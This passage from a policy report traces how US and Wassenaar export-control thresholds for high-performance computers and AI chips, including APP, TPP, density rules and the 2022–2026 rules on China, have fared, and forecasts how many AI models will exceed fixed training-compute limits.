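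Officials' published reasons for raising the threshold also became narrower. In 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the increase to 29 WT as "keeping up with technological advancement", without mentioning any military use. It estimated that without another increase the following year, exporters would have to file 600 more licence applications annually. In fiscal 2005, the Commerce Department had approved only 13 applications for computers of this class. The Wassenaar states did not agree to the next increase until December 2021, and the United States did not adopt it until 2023. If the estimate was right, exporters filed roughly 2,000 extra applications because of the delay.

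All the member states had to agree to each increase at an annual meeting. The United States then had to adopt it, which still required a presidential report to Congress and a 60-day wait. In December 2009, for example, Wassenaar states agreed to raise the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) adopted many of that meeting's other changes that September, but left the computer limit for a separate rule because the president had not yet reported to Congress. He did so on 7 February 2011, fourteen months after the agreement, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. By then, the US limit had been 0.75 WT for almost five years.

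Officials could also forget to update a number. While preparing the 2006 rule, the bureau found an old limit of 500 MTOPS in a section on how agencies processed certain licence applications. The main control level had risen several times since 1998, but officials had repeatedly overlooked this limit.

### Clusters again

The new formula did not solve the problem of clusters. Under its notes, exporters did not calculate an APP for processors linked by a local area network or by any connection that relied on software. They did have to add up the performance of processors that shared memory or worked together through specially designed hardware. The second group covered the proprietary clusters that the bureau said it wanted to control.

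By December 2022, the note on adding up processors' performance had been narrowed to processors that shared memory, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022). Processors counted as sharing memory only if each could reach any memory location in the system through hardware alone. A cluster therefore still fell outside the limit if each of its computers was below 70 WT.

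Governments separately controlled equipment specially designed to link computers at high speed. The limit for this equipment rose only from 1.25 to 2 gigabytes per second between 2006 and 2022, so it became stricter relative to computers. But the limit didn't apply to passive connections or to the controllers that attach a computer to a network.

Even for individual computers, the limit fell relative to the performance of the best chips. In 2005, the Wassenaar states also set a limit of 0.04 WT for the technology used to develop computers, based on what manufacturers expected a single chip to achieve by the end of 2007. The limit for complete computers was about nineteen times as high. By December 2022, the technology limit had risen to 24 WT, and the limit for complete computers was only about three times as high. If the technology limit still tracked the best chips, a computer with only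 three or four of them required a licence.

### When the measure is out of date

Officials could deal with faster scientific computers by raising the limit from 0.75 WT to 3 and then to 12.5, because APP still ranked those computers in the right order. Changing the limit does not help with AI chips, because APP is out of date as a measure of them.

APP ranks AI chips in the wrong order. Most of the multiplications in training a model don't need 64-bit precision, so a chip designer can leave out 64-bit circuits to make room for more 16-bit or 8-bit ones. The Wassenaar formula for APP gives a rate of zero to any processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers, however fast it is at anything else.

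Suppose an older AI chip performs 60 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 1,000 trillion 16-bit ones, and a newer chip performs only 2 trillion 64-bit operations but 2,500 trillion 16-bit ones. Neither counts as a vector processor. For training in 16-bit arithmetic, the newer chip's peak speed is two and a half times as high. Yet the older chip's APP is 18 WT and the newer chip's is 0.6 WT, which would have been below the limit even in 2006.

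Lowering the limit would not fix this. To cover the newer chip, officials would have to set the limit below 0.6 WT. That limit would also cover every ordinary processor capable of more than 2 trillion 64-bit operations per second, whether or not it was useful for training models. Any limit that covered the newer chip would also cover the older one, so officials could never restrict the better AI chip without restricting the worse one.

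CTP would have ranked these two chips correctly. Its word-length factor gives half credit for 16-bit operations, so the newer chip would score about two and a half times as high as the older one. Officials dropped CTP partly because it gave credit for short numbers, which overstated how well ordinary processors handled scientific work. They were right about the machines and uses they were concerned with in 2004, and 64-bit speed is still a reasonable measure for simulations that need high precision. TPP, the measure in later US chip rules, again gives credit for short numbers.

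### The supercomputer definition of 2022

In October 2022, the United States used a different fixed threshold to restrict exports for certain supercomputers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaFLOPS at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second. A room of that volume with a ten-foot ceiling would be about 64 feet square.

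This definition dealt with clusters better than APP did, because officials add up the capacity of the whole system whether or not its processors share memory. It also set a far higher limit, more than 400 times the speed of about 0.23 petaFLOPS at which a computer with ordinary processors reaches 70 WT.

Its 64-bit test has the same weakness as APP. A buyer would need about 1,700 of the older hypothetical chips to reach 100 petaFLOPS, but 50,000 of the newer ones, which together would have about 75 times the 16-bit speed of the older system. The 32-bit test narrows this gap. If the newer chip performed 50 trillion 32-bit operations per second, 4,000 of them would meet the definition, though they would still have six times the 16-bit speed of the older system. A designer who cut 32-bit circuits as well would widen the gap again.

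For scientific machines, the definition is likely to become too broad instead. If each processor performs 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, reaching 100 petaFLOPS takes 10,000 of them, which may not fit in 41,600 cubic feet. At 50 trillion each, it takes 2,000. As processors improve and engineers pack them more tightly, more universities and companies will be able to build a machine that meets the definition. An operator with more space could avoid the definition by spreading the same processors over a larger hall, so that no 41,600 cubic feet contained 100 petaFLOPS.

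## How have limits on AI chips fared since 2022?

The October 2022 rule that defined a supercomputer also set a limit for individual AI chips. The limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Officials have kept that figure for four years but have changed many of the rules around it. Nvidia designed chips that the first test did not restrict, so officials replaced the test a year later. The new test restricted a gaming card. In January 2026, the government agreed to consider sales to China of chips with scores of up to 21,000, more than four times the original limit.

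### The end of the sliding scale

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced a change of aim three weeks before the 2022 rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that US export controls used to follow a "sliding scale", which meant staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. Such a policy is frontier-relative, because each time American companies release a better product, an older one falls far enough behind to sell abroad. Sullivan said this approach no longer suited the times and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

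A fixed limit suits that aim because the lead grows without anyone amending the rule. If the best chip that China may buy stays the same while American companies double the speed of theirs, the gap doubles too. According to a commentary at the time, CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, the speech also aimed to degrade adversaries' abilities on the battlefield, as the measures against Russia were meant to do. The lead can grow without degrading those abilities.

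### The first test

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials evidently chose the limits to cover the A100.

The condition on interconnect speed made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so slow connections leave them idle. A gaming card may be just as fast at arithmetic, but it usually works alone. By restricting only chips with both fast arithmetic and fast interconnects, officials could cover the chips best suited to large training runs without restricting gaming cards.

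But a chip escaped the controls if it failed to meet just one condition, and Nvidia could slow the interconnect without slowing the chip's computation. Within about a month, it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023, it did the same with the much faster H100. The Chinese version, the H800, kept the H100's score of 15,832, more than three times the limit, but its interconnect speed was cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit speed from 34 trillion operations per second to about one trillion. That hardly matters for training AI models, but it leaves the chip with an adjusted peak performance of only 0.3 WT.

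Slower connections did not stop Chinese developers from training strong models. In a January 2026 letter reported by MeriTalk, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities on H800s by adapting its algorithms, software and hardware to one another, with extensive technical help from Nvidia. Moolenaar was arguing for tighter safeguards, so he had a reason to emphasise DeepSeek's success. Still, his explanation is plausible, because programmers can often keep chips calculating while data is on its way.

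### Total processing performance and density

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a new rule, which took effect that November. It dropped the interconnect condition and gave the score a name and a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count this as two operations, and the formula doubles MacTOPS to match, so TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. If a chip handles numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. The H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result.

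The rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have divided an H100 into four smaller chips. Each would have had a TPP of 3,958, below the limit, and a buyer could have linked the four to recover much of the original's performance. But each smaller chip would have the same density as the H100, 19.4, so a density limit would cover them.

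Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) and PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* list the resulting limits. For chips that companies sell to data centres, they work as follows:

- An exporter needs a full licence if the TPP is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the density is at least 5.92.
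- An exporter has to notify the government first, and may get faster approval, if the TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and the density is between 1.6 and 5.92. The same applies to a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

The table applies the formulas to Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
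| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| L20 | 119.5 | 16 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 |
| L2 | 193 | 8 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 8 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 |
| RTX 4090D | 588.4 | 8 | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 |

Nvidia's A100 is just above both the TPP limit and the highest density limit, so both limits are close to the performance of a chip launched in 2020.

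After the 2023 change, Nvidia produced the H20, L20 and L2 for China, each just below a different limit. The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit. The L20's density is 3.14, and a density of 3.2 would have required notification. The L2's TPP is below 1,600, so its density doesn't matter.

The density limit did make this kind of design more expensive. A chip with the H20's TPP has to cover at least 740 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2. Nvidia used a piece of silicon as large as the H100's for a chip with 85 per cent less arithmetic speed.

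But neither TPP nor density accounts for memory. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. This matters most once a model is in use, because the chips have to read much of the model from memory to generate each word, and they often spend longer on that than on the arithmetic. The House Select Committee on China noted in a 2025 press release, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review*, that the H20 far outperformed anything Chinese companies mass-produced, especially in memory. It also called the chips instrumental in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Specialists had made a similar complaint about MTOPS in 2000.

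### Gaming cards and server processors

Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a gaming card, within days of the October 2022 rule. Its TPP of 5,285 exceeded the rule's limit, but the controls did not cover it because it lacked a fast interconnect. Officials dropped the interconnect condition a year later, which brought the card under the controls. In the 1990s, ordinary computers took years to overtake each export limit, whereas this consumer card already exceeded the 2022 limit when officials published it.

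Officials anticipated part of this problem, so the 2023 rule exempts chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. Above that, exporters can use the notification procedure. Nvidia made the 4090D for China by disabling about a tenth of the 4090's processing units, which brought the TPP down to 4,707. If Nvidia had marketed the same card for data centres, it would have needed a full licence because of the card's density of 7.7. Buyers can still install the card in a data centre.

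Nvidia had to cut TPP by 11 per cent to bring the RTX 4090 below the limit, but by 29 per cent for its successor, the RTX 5090 of 2025. The 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700 and its Chinese version, the 5090D, about 4,750. The cheaper RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600, so a successor a third faster would also reach the limit.

General-purpose processors are approaching the same limits. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, looked for central processing units (CPUs) among more than 900 AI chip products. It found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 might need a full licence for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to fall under the notification procedure.

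CPUs reached these limits because their designers had added circuits that multiply and add grids of numbers, the main computation in AI models. Manufacturers rarely publish the figure that the formula requires, so CSET often calculated it from the number of cores, the operations each core performs per cycle and the clock speed. Suppose a server processor has 64 cores, each performing 2,048 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers at 3 gigahertz. Together they perform 393 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 3,150. The exporter has to notify the government unless the silicon covers more than about 1,970 square millimetres. The result depends on whether the exporter uses the processor's normal clock speed or its temporary higher one, and the bureau had not specified which.

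CSET thinks officials probably didn't mean to cover CPUs. The officials listed other kinds of chip, such as graphics processors, but not CPUs, which they did mention in a separate anti-terrorism control that they updated at the same time. But covering CPUs may not be a mistake. Alibaba Cloud was advertising Xeon CPUs as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia chips with Xeons for some applications. If Chinese companies run their models on CPUs, they can use more of their scarce AI chips for training.

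Restrictions also put chipmakers' sales at risk. Intel earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China. CSET expected Intel and AMD to disable the new circuits in versions for the Chinese market, as Nvidia had done with its own chips. But it warned that even narrow restrictions could lead Chinese customers to switch to domestic processors before they had to.

### Selling China the fourth-best chip

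The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, although the chip complied with the published limits. Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that sales could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The Hill reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to a wider deal on rare earths and said China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip.

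This repeated the reasoning of the sliding scale, under which an export is acceptable when the seller has several better products, so the threshold rises each time the seller launches another one. The threshold doesn't depend on what the buyer can do with the chip or what the buyer could get elsewhere.

Moolenaar objected to the second omission. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) reports that he wrote to Lutnick on 18 July to ask for a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above what Chinese companies could make. He wanted American companies to keep their market share in China without giving the Chinese military chips much better than its own suppliers could offer. He agreed with Lutnick that the limit should move, but wanted it set relative to China's best chip.

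### The rolling technical threshold

Moolenaar developed the idea in a second letter, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) published that August. His "rolling technical threshold" would allow sales to China of chips no more than marginally better than the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could produce at a commercially relevant scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security would compare the two countries' chips on four measures it already used: TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. Intelligence agencies would assess China's chips each year, with at least medium confidence, and the bureau would set the limit based on their assessment.

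Suppose the best American chip has a TPP of 36,000, the previous generation has 16,000 and China's best has 5,000. A rule that allows sales of chips one generation behind permits 16,000, while a rolling threshold 20 per cent above China's best permits 6,000. Some years later, the best American chip has 80,000, the one before it has 36,000 and China's best has 8,000. The first rule now permits 36,000 and the rolling threshold 9,600, while a fixed limit would still be at 4,800. American progress alone does not raise the rolling threshold, because it depends only on China's best chip.

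Moolenaar's threshold is slightly above the lowest limit that Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart considered useful in their 1995 Stanford study. They based the maximum on the needs of military users, whereas he proposed limiting China's total computing power, from its own chips and imports together, to 10 per cent of that of the United States. Otherwise, he warned, the country could suffer "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

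His figures can be used to estimate how many chips that cap would let China import. The Commerce Department expected Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, to make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips. If all chips were equally powerful, 10 per cent of the American total would be 1.4 million, and China could import about 1.2 million chips in a year on top of Huawei's. This estimate is rough, because chips differ in power and the cap applies to accumulated computing power rather than one year's purchases, but it suggests that the proposal leaves room for large sales.

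Moolenaar also wanted the same threshold to apply when Chinese companies rented American chips through cloud providers, and he wanted American customers to get priority for new chips. He warned in his letter that selling China chips even moderately better than its own would undermine the American companies that build AI models and run data centres, yet he proposed selling it marginally better ones. The size of the margin he would accept therefore matters a great deal, but he didn't give a figure.

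Officials would also need to know what China can make, which is hard to judge. Analysts estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of around 12,500. That is more than five times the H20's TPP, but the H20 has faster memory. The bureau would have to decide whether a chip must stay below the threshold on all four measures or only on average. The H20 would fail the first test because of its memory, but it may pass the second.

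It is also doubtful that the 910C counts as a Chinese chip. In a December letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited an analysis by the firm TechInsights that found that TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea made the chip's critical components. If officials accept the 910C as the reference point, the threshold is above 12,500. If they exclude it, they have to estimate what Chinese factories could produce without such parts, and China's government could influence that estimate.

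### The rule of January 2026

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China, in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule that followed in January applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the MI325X at 20,800 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes per second, and the H200 at 15,832 and 4,800. Officials seem to have set these limits just above the AMD chip's figures, as they had once set a limit just below the A100's.

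The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so the government was prepared to consider selling China the arithmetic speed it had tried to withhold in 2022. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, but the TPP of Huawei's 910C is only about a quarter lower than the H200's. Someone who accepts the 910C as China's own could defend the H200 as a modest improvement, at least in arithmetic speed, but someone who doesn't would consider it several years ahead of what China can make.

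The new limits were based on relative reasoning, but they are fixed. No clause raises them when Nvidia or AMD launches a better chip. The 4,800 limit still determines which chips need a full licence.

The rule's conditions are more original. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits the new review to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the bureau published the rule. An exporter may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in a chip model's specifications since its launch.

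These conditions address a practice that officials had failed to prevent in 2022 and 2023, designing chips to fit a limit. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its allowance, which is half of those sales, is zero. The volume condition is also relative. If American customers move to newer chips, they buy less of the older one, and China's allowance for it grows more slowly. An exporter can ship large quantities of an obsolete chip to China only if it has sold even more in the United States.

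The exporter must also show that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. The bureau wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a much weaker aim than Sullivan's. It expected about 100 additional licence applications a year.

### Sales and new rules since January 2026

The new policy produced few sales at first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then, the obstacle was largely the Chinese government. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first H200s, but that China was approving imports case by case. Each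 company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Meanwhile, domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but she didn't give a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not allowed large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

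American officials spent much of the year working out which buyers and locations the rules covered. On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible enforcement gap of about 18 months before that, though Trump administration officials disagreed over whether it had existed.

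The data-centre rule of November 2026 then restricted remote access for companies from China and other listed countries. Morrison Foerster explain that its limit of 12,000,000 TPP covers several data centres together if they share resources and balance work as one system. The computer controls of the 1990s, by contrast, did not count links over a local network. The rule also applies if a data centre buys the chips first and starts serving these companies later.

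The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced.

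The limit of 12,000,000 TPP will become stricter as chips improve. It is equivalent to about 2,400 A100s, 760 H200s, or 334 of Nvidia's B200s, which are Blackwell chips with a TPP of 36,000 each. If a later chip is four times as fast as the B200, 84 of them will exceed the limit. The limit would then be over-inclusive if the aim is to restrict only large training projects.

Congress may now set its own limit. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that lawmakers had moved three export control measures into the annual defence bill. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the measures the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.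 The defence bill had not become law by 5 December. A ban with a term of months allows for the possibility that a chip will matter less as it ages, and leaves open what to do afterwards.

### Does a fixed or a moving limit work better for chips?

The best argument for a fixed limit is that it holds buyers further behind the leading chips as those chips improve, without further decisions. A TPP of 4,800 was 96 per cent of the A100's, 30 per cent of the H100's and 13 per cent of the B200's. Over the four years between the A100 and the B200, the TPP of Nvidia's leading chip grew about sevenfold, doubling roughly every 17 months, although the B200 uses two large pieces of silicon instead of one. A country that could buy only chips below the limit would need at least eight of them to match one B200, and would have to pay for extra electricity and networking.

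Companies should also benefit from certainty, because an engineer can calculate TPP before a chip exists. This let Nvidia plan products for China and stop 32 points short of a limit. Officials then removed much of that certainty by changing the test after a year and stopping sales of a chip that complied with it. The case-by-case policy provides even less. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, so the speed of an approval may depend on who is in charge.

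The gap widens only if the buyer has no other supplier. If China can make a chip with a TPP of 12,500, a limit of 4,800 no longer determines the best chip its developers can use. This is the strongest argument for a moving limit. After that point, American companies lose sales, their Chinese competitors gain customers and experience, and the controls withhold performance that the buyer already has.

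But a country can have chips of a given quality without having enough of them. Huawei was expected to produce 200,000 chips in 2025, a tiny number compared with American purchases, so importing chips no better than Huawei's would still have added to China's computing power. The Stanford researchers could largely ignore quantity in 1995, because dealers sold the computers they considered uncontrollable in large numbers worldwide. While AI chips are in short supply, restricting exports of chips that only match China's own can still limit its computing power, but it will stop doing so if Chinese factories catch up in volume.

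The H200 sales don't show whether a moving limit would have kept China dependent on American chips, as its supporters hoped. After the United States relaxed its policy, China restricted imports of the chips to reduce that dependence, even though Chinese companies apparently wanted them, given their growing need for computing power. Supporters had assumed that the companies would buy whatever Washington allowed. Relaxing the policy earlier, before Huawei had much to offer, might have worked better, but these sales can't confirm that.

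Supporters of fixed and moving limits have both had to account for the quantity of chips as well as the performance of each one. Moolenaar wanted to cap China's total computing power at a tenth of the American total, the January 2026 rule ties exports to American sales, and the November rule adds up the TPP of whole data centres. A limit on the individual chip can't cap total computing power, wherever it is set, because a buyer with enough money and electricity can connect more H20s, just as buyers in the 1990s connected more workstations.

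## Why does a fixed training-compute limit cover more models each year?

Developers connect more chips every year to train their models, so a growing number of models exceed any fixed limit on training compute. A company can't get around the limit by adding chips, because it applies to the total number of operations across all of them. Four known models had exceeded the European limit of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, and at least 33 had by mid-2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect about 165 by the end of 2028.

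### How soon the leaders reach a limit

Most of these counts rely on a database kept by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. In 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Compute for the ten largest models at any time had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and compute for the largest language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval 3.1 to 7.3). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, also gives fivefold growth for leading language models, and Epoch AI now puts the interval at four to six.

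If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the number of years it takes to grow tenfold is:

T = log 10 ÷ log *g*

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.5 times a year, it increases tenfold in about eighteen months. If it grows sixfold a year, that takes about fifteen months. At the slower rate, lawmakers who set a limit at ten times the largest run so far can expect the first model to exceed it about a year and a half later. Even a limit at a thousand times the largest run would last only about four and a half years.

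Lawmakers left little room for growth in training compute. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order set a limit of 10^26 operations, about five times the estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, exceeded that limit in February 2025. GPT-4 was already above the European limit when negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023.

The training compute of today's leading models is harder to estimate. Growth of 4.5 times a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives about 4 × 10^26 FLOP by February 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. The same growth gives about 6 × 10^27 by December 2026, but public estimates are much lower. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known run. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put the leading models at roughly 10^27 in late November, according to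 EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Either the largest runs have grown more slowly since early 2025, or companies no longer publish enough for outsiders to identify larger ones.

### More money, cheaper computation and longer runs

A developer's training compute depends on how much it spends and how many operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year, and that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold annual growth in training compute.

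Some of the extra spending pays for longer runs. Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training their leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Using the same chips for 40 per cent longer costs about 40 per cent more, so longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 in the 3.5-fold rise in cost. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from using more, or more expensive, equipment at any one time. These rates cover slightly different periods, so the division is approximate, but spending on equipment is clearly the largest cause.

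Company budgets show the same pattern. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to $433 million for the whole of 2023 but almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, Epoch AI reports. These totals also include spending on experiments and on running models for customers, so they don't show exactly how fast training budgets are growing.

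Longer training runs will probably be the first of the three causes to stop contributing. Epoch AI estimates that a run of more than about nine months is rarely worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, the leaders will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 17, unless developers made up for the loss, for example by buying more chips.

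Spending by the leading companies determines when the first model exceeds a limit. The number of companies that follow depends more on the cost of reaching the limit, which falls as computation gets cheaper.

### The cost of 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) provides the figures for a rough calculation. In mid-2023, an Nvidia H100 cost between $24,000 and $48,000, including its share of servers and networking. Its peak speed was 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, of which developers achieved 20 to 60 per cent in training. With a price of $36,000 and 40 per cent utilisation, the calculation is as follows:

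1. Each chip performs 396 trillion useful operations per second.
2. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^10 seconds on one chip, or about 800 years.
3. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 2,900 chips, which cost about $105 million.
4. If the equipment loses 36 per cent of its value each year, which is Epoch AI's assumption, it loses about 11.5 per cent in 100 days. The run therefore costs about $12 million.

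The cost is about $5 million at the most favourable price and utilisation in those ranges, and about $32 million at the least favourable. These figures exclude electricity, staff and failed experiments, but they are consistent with the little that developers have disclosed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $44 million by this calculation.

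If performance per dollar rises by 49 per cent a year, each dollar buys 3.3 times as much computation after three years. The table applies this increase to the calculation above.

| Training compute | Cost of the run, mid-2023 | Cost of the run, mid-2026 | Price of the equipment, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $12 million | $4 million | $32 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $120 million | $37 million | $320 million |

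Training with lower-precision numbers can cut the cost further. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and a limit in FLOP, unlike one in TPP, counts both kinds of operation equally. A developer that switched to 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation could therefore reach 10^25 FLOP for half the money.

The falling cost of reaching a compute limit weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that such limits spare companies that can't afford to comply. A company that rents its chips doesn't need $32 million for equipment, and many start-ups could afford a training run of a few million dollars.

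### Forecasting the number of models

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each limit from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which covers models that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024, because models often enter the database months after their release. Their method has five steps:

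1. They project the total compute that the world will use for AI. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while an analysis of chip supply and investment suggested 3.4-fold growth in compute for AI. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, for a median of about 4.1.
2. They assign 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.
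3. They assume that the largest run takes between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute.
4. They divide the training compute among bands of model size, each spanning a factor of ten. Each band gets roughly ten times as much compute as the band below it, as in past years.
5. They draw models at random from each band until they have used up its compute, and count the models above each limit. They repeat the whole process 1,000 times.

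In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models with at least a tenth of its compute accounted for 90 per cent of the year's total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. That share would be enough to train about a dozen models at 10^25 FLOP each. Models with between a hundredth and a tenth of Gemini Ultra's compute accounted for another 8.6 per cent.

The count rises partly because models further behind the leader exceed the limit as the largest run grows. When the limit is close to the largest run, only some models in the top band exceed it. Once the largest run reaches ten times the limit, all of the top band exceeds it, and models in the next band then begin to do so. Models that have already exceeded the limit also stay in the count. The total would therefore rise even if developers released the same number of large models every year, and Kumar and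 Manning do expect the number of new models within a factor of ten of the leader to stay at around 15.

The table shows their medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets, beside Epoch AI's own median projections.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 FLOP (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | – |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
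| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |

The median for the European limit rises by 22 models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. Each year adds more models than the last, although the percentage growth slows.

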